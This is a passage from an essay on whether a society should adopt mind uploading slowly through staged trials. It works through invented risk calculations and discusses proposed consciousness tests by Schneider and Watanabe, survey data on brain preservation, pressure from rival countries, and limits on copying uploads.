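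2. Nobody yet knows whether it would be a mistake.
3. Waiting, or running small trials first, will teach the society something that could change its decision.

So it should adopt uploading slowly.

Premise 1 is true of destructive scans, and the disagreements about consciousness and survival are good evidence for premise 2. The conclusion also requires that the lessons justify the delay, which depends on how much a society would learn.

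Premise 3 is true of new drugs, so people may accept it for uploading without much thought. But drug trials work partly because researchers can tell when a patient has died. If uploading killed a patient and left a faithful copy, the copy would come to every appointment and say it felt fine, so the trial would not reveal the death.

### Four stages

Here is one possible sequence, with invented numbers. It starts with the people who have least to lose.

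| Stage | Who may upload | Evidence needed to move on | What should halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving originals | 30 volunteers, scanned without harm to their brains | Each upload matches its original on secret tests about as well as the original matches himself a month later | Distress that staff can't explain or relieve |
| The dying | 300 patients with fatal illnesses | No serious new fault for five years | Uploads deteriorate, or clinics exaggerate patients' chances |
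| Limited numbers | 10,000 healthy adults, chosen by lottery | Hosts keep their contracts, and uploads and biological people can both earn a living | Employers press people to upload, or somebody copies uploads illegally |
| General access | Any adult | Reviews continue every few years | The biological population falls below an agreed size |

The first stage gives the best evidence about fidelity, because staff can test an upload and its living original on the same day. But it needs a non-destructive scanner far better than any that exists. A society with only destructive scans would have to begin with the dying and compare each upload's results with those of tests the original person took while still well.

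The size of a trial limits which faults it can find. Suppose each upload has an independent chance $r$ of developing some fault. The chance that $n$ uploads all escape it is $(1-r)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when

$$r\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 uploads show no seizures, reviewers can be fairly confident that seizures affect fewer than 1 in 100. If 10,000 show none, they can be equally confident that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. Faults that develop slowly would take longer to find, but a few volunteers could agree to run at ten times normal speed so that these faults appeared sooner. They would live through a century during a ten-year trial, although they would hear their families speak very slowly.

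Halting a stage should mean stopping new scans while keeping existing uploads running, because shutting them down might kill the people whose welfare prompted the halt. Legislators should also write the halt conditions before the first scan, because by the third stage thousands of uploads would have relatives, employers and investors who wanted the programme to continue. In Scientific American, Baum warns that if we wait until the technology exists, it could be too late to work out what to do with it.

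A trial stays small only if nobody copies the participants, so the first three stages should ban copying, except for backups that nobody runs.

### What the trials would miss

The stages could reveal brain damage, distress, broken contracts and falling wages. They couldn't reveal whether faithful uploads were conscious, because a faithful upload would say it was conscious whether or not it had any experience. Testimony from 10,000 uploads would therefore be no better evidence than testimony from one. The trials also couldn't show whether the patients had survived, since an upload that was somebody else would still remember being the patient.

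In *Killed by bad philosophy*, Hayworth (2010) expects experience to settle these doubts. He imagines a man with an aneurysm deep in his brain. A surgeon offers to cool the man's brain until all activity stops, which would allow an hour to operate. The man refuses because he thinks stopping the activity would end his conscious self. The aneurysm kills him, and a few years later his wife reads that a dozen patients are living normally after the same operation. Surgeons do perform this operation. Hayworth predicts that once clinics have uploaded a few people, asking whether an upload is the same person will seem as silly as asking it about somebody with a transplanted heart.

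The comparison works as a warning that hesitation can kill, but it supports the prediction less well. The cooled patients wake up with the same living brains, and everyone agrees that working human brains support consciousness, so their recovery is good evidence that they are conscious. An upload's apparent recovery is evidence of consciousness only for people who already think a computer can do what the brain did.

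Hayworth may still be right about what people will come to believe. Chalmers similarly expects that doubting the consciousness of partial uploads will one day seem like doubting that of people of another ethnicity or gender. Staged adoption could then make people more confident at every review without giving them better evidence. This does no harm if uploads are conscious, but if they aren't, people would accept in stages a disaster they might have refused all at once. As a precaution, reviewers could write down, before the first stage, how likely they think it is that uploads are conscious. Any reviewer who later became more confident would have to say what evidence had changed their mind.

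Waiting might also help by giving neuroscientists time to learn more about which brain activity accompanies experience in living people. With a running emulation, they might trace every step that leads an upload to say "I am in pain". But a faithful emulation goes through the same steps as the original brain, so the same explanation would fit both. A better test would have to give different results for an upload that felt something and one that didn't.

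### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider wants to check for missing experience while a volunteer still has most of her brain. As Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) explain in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, doctors would temporarily suppress activity in one small part of the volunteer's brain and let a silicon chip do the work instead. The volunteer would attend to her own experience and tell the doctors if part of it had disappeared, in which case they would stop. Otherwise they would go on to the next part, until chips had replaced the whole brain.

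Schneider trusts what a person with a single small chip reports about their experience, because they still have nearly all of the brain that produced their consciousness and judgement. She doesn't trust the same report from a complete upload, because a system that felt nothing might also make it. If the chips passed at every step, she would take that as good evidence that they support experience. One failure wouldn't prove that chips can't, because the engineers might have built a bad one.

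Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the test has an "audience problem". People who already think silicon can support consciousness don't need it, and people who doubt this shouldn't find it convincing. Suppose there are 1,000 replacements, and Schneider distrusts the patient's report after the last one. After 999, the patient is almost the same system and says almost the same thing, so a doubter needs some reason to trust the earlier report.

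Taking a different view of introspection doesn't remove the doubt either. Some philosophers think genuine introspection can't be mistaken, because it contains the experience it is about. On that view, the doubter must ask whether a patient with many chips is still introspecting or only producing the same words by another process. If introspection is fallible, the patient may be introspecting and getting it wrong. Udell and Schwitzgebel add that going slowly doesn't protect against error, because people sometimes make a mistake more easily when they approach it gradually.

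They illustrate the objection with a deliberately crude model of the brain. One region checks what a person is experiencing by sending queries to the others, and another normally produces the feeling of thirst. A chip replaces the thirst region and answers queries with the signal the living region would have sent. After careful attention, the patient concludes that she still feels thirsty. The chip's makers only wanted it to do the region's job, which includes answering queries, and did not intend to deceive her.

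If the chips match the living regions perfectly, this objection is decisive, because every patient will pass. But Schneider thinks real chips will differ from neurons at the finest scale, so a patient might notice a loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that the chips don't support experience, and that a patient would notice the loss 30 per cent of the time. If she passes, the chance that they don't support experience falls to

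$$\frac{0.2\times 0.7}{0.2\times 0.7+0.8}\approx 0.15.$$

Testing more patients with the same chips would add little, since whatever hid the loss from the first patient would probably hide it from the rest. Anyone who doubts that patients could notice the loss at all will replace the 30 per cent with a figure close to zero.

Udell and Schwitzgebel still see a use for the test. A machine could imitate a person's behaviour while being organised quite differently inside, and replacing a brain part by part might expose this. Supporters of integrated information theory, who care about that organisation, could use the test to check how faithfully it had been reproduced, while relying on the theory to answer the question about consciousness.

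Schneider also designed a test for artificial intelligence with Edwin Turner. Testers keep a system from learning much about consciousness, then see whether it can talk sensibly about ideas such as surviving the deletion of its program. An upload couldn't take this test fairly, because it would remember such ideas from a lifetime of ghost stories and body-swap films. In Daily Nous' *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, Schneider says she has consistently argued for a toolkit of tests, including integrated information theory. Several tests are better than one if they can fail for different reasons. But the two that rely on what the subject says can fail for the same reason, and a measure based on a theory will persuade only people who accept the theory.

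### Joining a living hemisphere to an artificial one

In *Creating Conscious Machines*, Watanabe (2024), the neuroscientist who proposed uploading people by way of artificial hemispheres, suggests the more drastic test of connecting the machine to a human brain and "seeing for ourselves". He suggests this because his laboratory at the University of Tokyo holds that nobody can test a machine for consciousness by observing it from outside.

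Each side of the brain processes the opposite half of what a person sees. A thick bundle of nerve fibres, the corpus callosum, joins the two sides. *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (Watanabe, 2014) starts from Roger Sperry's observation that patients have two independent streams of consciousness after surgeons cut this bundle. Practical Ethics infers that the intact bundle merges the two streams.

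In Watanabe's test, an artificial hemisphere replaces one living hemisphere, and the scientist checks whether he experiences anything in the half of his visual field that the device handles. In OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), Watanabe envisions replacing a hemisphere of "our own brain", so the scientist would be his own subject. According to the University of Tokyo's *Information on Regular Admission*, surgeons would cut the fibres between the hemispheres and insert a flat, double-sided sheet of electrodes that could read from and write to every fibre. No existing interface is that precise.

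This has an advantage over the later steps of the chip test, because the tester keeps a whole living hemisphere. He can also look at a red wall and compare the two halves of his view. If he reported that the device's half was blank, that would be strong evidence that something was missing.

A pass would prove much less. Udell and Schwitzgebel don't discuss Watanabe, but their objection to the chip test applies here too. The living hemisphere gets information about the device's side only through the electrodes. If the device sends exactly the same signals as a living hemisphere would, the tester will say the wall is red all the way across, whether or not the device has any experience.

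Watanabe could answer that the tester actually sees the wall, so he isn't relying on his own words. Even if he does see it, the experience might occur entirely in his living hemisphere, with the device acting as an elaborate camera. Or he might only believe that he sees the whole wall, as some people who have gone blind insist that they can see. Passing the test also wouldn't show that an upload with two artificial hemispheres could be conscious by itself.

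Both tests are therefore better at revealing failure than confirming success. A cautious society should use them if they become safe enough, and stop if a volunteer reports that part of her experience has gone, but it shouldn't treat repeated passes as proof of success.

### Waiting ten years: an illustration

How much a trial has to detect depends on how many people die while it runs. In this illustration, all the numbers are invented. A country has 100 million people, all of whom would choose destructive uploading. There is a 20 per cent chance that uploading kills, either because the uploads feel nothing or because they are other people. If everyone uploads at once, the expected number of deaths is

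$$0.2\times 100\text{ million}=20\text{ million}.$$

Suppose the government instead uploads 10,000 people and watches them for ten years. Meanwhile, 1 million of the others die each year from ordinary causes, which leaves 89.99 million people at the end. If uploading kills, the trial has a chance $d$ of detecting this, and then nobody else uploads. If it detects nothing, everybody does. In millions, the expected deaths are

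$$10+0.2\times 0.01+0.2\times(1-d)\times 89.99.$$

The first term is the number of people who die waiting, the second is the expected deaths in the trial, and the third is the expected deaths afterwards if the trial misses the problem. If the trial detects failure 90 per cent of the time, the total is about 11.8 million deaths. If it never detects failure, the total is 28 million, because the country waits ten years and then takes the same risk. The trial and uploading everyone at once lead to the same number of expected deaths when $d$ is about 44 per cent.

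The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Uploading kills everyone who tries it or nobody.
- No participant would otherwise have died during the trial.
- The trial never gives a false alarm.
- There are no births, and nobody changes his mind.
- Every death counts equally, whatever its cause and the person's age.

The calculation depends most on the assumptions that every death counts equally and that the trial never gives a false alarm. People who die waiting are mostly old, so they lose less biological life than a healthy 30-year-old whom uploading kills. If uploads live for centuries, though, both lose roughly the same. A false alarm would deprive nearly 90 million people of whatever extra life uploading offers, but the calculation leaves this out because they wouldn't die at once.

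The expected number of deaths also doesn't show how likely it is that everyone dies. If everyone uploads on the first day, there is a 20 per cent chance that the whole population dies. A trial that detects failure 30 per cent of the time reduces that chance to 14 per cent but raises expected deaths to 22.6 million. Someone who especially fears losing everybody could reasonably prefer the trial.

The length of the trial also matters. With the same risks, a two-year trial would break even if it detected failure about 8 per cent of the time, while a twenty-year trial would have to detect it every time. A short trial will find fewer faults that develop slowly, but it doesn't have to find many to be worthwhile.

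A detection rate of 90 per cent seems reasonable for damage such as seizures or missing memories. But part of the 20 per cent risk may come from philosophical possibilities that trials can't reveal. Suppose trials detect 90 per cent of the first kind of failure and none of the second.

| Percentage points of the 20 per cent risk that trials could reveal | Overall detection rate | Expected deaths with a ten-year trial |
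|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 11.8 million |
| 10 | 45% | 19.9 million |
| 5 | 22.5% | 24.0 million |
| 0 | 0% | 28.0 million |

About half of the risk therefore has to be the kind that trials can reveal. Someone whose main worry is bad scans has good reason to support a trial. But this argument for waiting is weak for someone who trusts the engineers and worries instead that computers can't be conscious. That worry is a reason not to upload at all, or to keep a large biological population permanently.

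Most of the harm comes from making people who are about to die wait. Suppose the government lets them upload during the ten years, which would require a much larger second stage. If all 10 million upload in time, 2 million of them are expected to die instead of 10 million. Total expected deaths are then about 3.8 million if trials detect failure 90 per cent of the time, and 20 million if they never do, which is no worse than uploading everyone at once. But many people die too suddenly for a scan. If half of the 10 million did, the trial would have to detect failure about 22 per cent of the time to match uploading everyone at once.

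If uploads disrupt society, a programme that uploads a million dying people a year would bring the disruption sooner than a small trial would. The ban on copying and reliable funding for hosts would have to be in place before the programme grew that large.

### Preserving the brains of people who die waiting

A society could instead preserve the brains of the dying and decide later whether to upload them. Hayworth proposes fixing the brain with chemicals and embedding it in plastic. He says it would then stay unchanged for thousands of years. Other methods use very low temperatures, with or without chemical fixation. People who died during the trial could be uploaded after it if the results were good.

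*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 American doctors. The doctors considered a case in which preservation began within minutes of cardiac arrest and the patient's brain proved to be intact down to its synapses. They estimated the chance that enough of his memory and personality remained to revive him, even in the distant future. The median estimate was 25.5 per cent. Asked more generally whether preservation might allow revival, 27.9 per cent found it plausible and 47 per cent implausible.

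The survey report compares the 25.5 per cent with the 22 per cent of patients who reach hospital alive after resuscitation for a cardiac arrest elsewhere. The comparison is misleading because researchers got the resuscitation figure by counting survivors, whereas nobody has revived a preserved person. Most doctors also have no special knowledge of how brains store memories.

Neuroscientists are somewhat more hopeful. In a survey reported in *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), their median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain could be emulated was 40 per cent, rising to 62 per cent if researchers had also recorded from the brain's cells during life. This suggests recording from patients who plan to be preserved, as far as doctors can do so safely. The median neuroscientist expected the first human emulation around 2125, so a brain preserved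 today may need to be stored for a century. Only 12.1 per cent of the invited memory specialists and 7.3 per cent of the other neuroscientists responded, so their answers may not represent the field.

People who work in *biostasis*, the preservation of people in the hope of later revival, are more optimistic still. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 of them how likely it was that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025. The average answer was 62 per cent. A single success would be enough, so a typical patient's chance could be lower. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose this work are likely to be optimists.

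The same practitioners also estimated what could go wrong for an imagined person who had signed up and died within a month. On average, they gave a 38 per cent chance that even ideal preservation would lose too much information, 36 per cent that the person would die too far from a provider, 35 per cent that the staff would do the job badly, and 33 per cent that the storage organisation would fail. These risks overlap, so multiplying the figures would not give an overall chance of success.

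In the illustration, suppose that all 10 million people who die waiting have their brains preserved, and use the doctors' 25.5 per cent. Since uploading has an 80 per cent chance of not killing them, preservation saves an expected

$$10\text{ million}\times 0.255\times 0.8\approx 2\text{ million}.$$

The detection rate at which the trial breaks even falls from 44 to about 33 per cent. But few people may choose preservation. In *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021), 20 per cent of 1,487 respondents were interested in signing up and only 6 per cent had decided to. If 6 per cent of those who died waiting were preserved, the expected number saved would be only about 120,000.

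But 25.5 per cent is probably too low for this illustration. A destructive scan begins by preserving the brain, so in a country where such scans already work, technicians would know how to preserve a brain well enough. They would also have to store it for ten years instead of a hundred. Preserving people promptly could then save almost as many as uploading them while they were dying. It would also avoid adding millions of uploads to the economy before anyone had seen how the first few thousand fared.

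The law would have to change for preservation to work this well. Providers may now begin only after a patient's heart has stopped and a doctor has declared death, by which time clots can block the chemicals. A prosecutor might treat starting earlier as killing the patient. In the survey of doctors, 70.7 per cent would allow a dying patient to take a blood thinner beforehand to prevent clots. For patients who had chosen an assisted death, 44.3 per cent would let preservation begin after the patient lost consciousness but before the heart stopped, and 28.8 per cent would not.

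Preservation doesn't settle whether an emulation would be a revival of the person, and McKenzie and colleagues found practitioners divided on the question. For someone who thinks he survives only if his own brain does, a stored brain is useful only if doctors can eventually repair it. On average, the practitioners put the chance that any of today's preserved people could ever be revived at 53 per cent using molecular machines and 23 per cent using less precise methods of repairing cells.

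### When other countries don't wait

A country can't run a ten-year trial in isolation. If a neighbour opens its clinics to anyone who can pay, people will travel there instead of waiting for the results. Suppose 20 million of the country's 100 million people go in the first month. If there is a 20 per cent chance that uploading kills people, the expected number of deaths is 4 million.

Other countries could also learn from the neighbour's haste without scanning anyone themselves, for example if thousands of its uploads developed dementia. But its clinics might hide their failures, and its faithful uploads would provide no more evidence about consciousness than faithful uploads anywhere else. A cautious country could offer free follow-up tests to citizens who came home after uploading abroad, in exchange for permission to publish the results.

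Rivals also make delay riskier. If a neighbouring country's uploads are fast, cheap and easy to copy, the cautious country may lose its industries and then its ability to defend itself, so its government will be tempted to skip the remaining stages. But if uploading kills the people who undergo it, the neighbour has destroyed its own population, and copying its decision would be a terrible response. The cautious country could still be in danger, because uploads could win a war even if they felt nothing.

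This is a reason to shorten the stages and negotiate limits on copying, but not to abandon trials. Even two years of trials would be enough to find many of the worst faults. A rival also has little reason to break an agreement on copying in the early stages if its own government fears losing control of its uploads.

### Cheap computers and a sudden change

Delay might also make the eventual change more abrupt. Computers will keep getting cheaper during the trials, because most demand for them has nothing to do with uploading. When the government finally lifts its limits, anyone with a good upload could run far more copies than would have been possible when the trials began.

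Suppose running an upload costs $1 million a year at first, and the price halves every two years. A company with a budget of $1 billion a year could initially run 1,000 uploads. After ten years the price would be $31,250, and the same budget would pay for 32,000. If uploading were allowed throughout, people would see the number double every two years and could adjust their wages, taxes and laws along the way. If a complete ban were lifted after those ten years, the company could start all 32,000 in the same week, and every other company could start its own uploads then too.

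This is a stronger objection to a moratorium than to staged adoption. During the stages, some uploads live and work among everyone else, so their neighbours, courts and employers gain experience with them. But if the limit stays at 10,000 for a decade, cheap computing accumulates almost as it would under a ban. One answer is to raise the limit every year unless the reviewers find a reason to stop. Many more people would then upload before anyone knew about faults that are slow to appear, so the limit shouldn't start rising until the first trials with dying people have finished.

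Copying is a greater danger here than scanning. Clinics would need years to scan millions of brains, however cheap computers became, but a company could copy one skilled upload thousands of times in an afternoon. A government could therefore open scanning to every adult while setting a separate limit on copies and raising it over many years. It could limit how fast uploads run in the same way.

Those limits would be harder to enforce after a long delay. Inspectors know where to look when a single upload needs a building full of machines, but not if it can run on equipment that any office might own. A government that plans to wait should use the early years to set up inspections and register the hardware that can run an upload, while there is still little of it.
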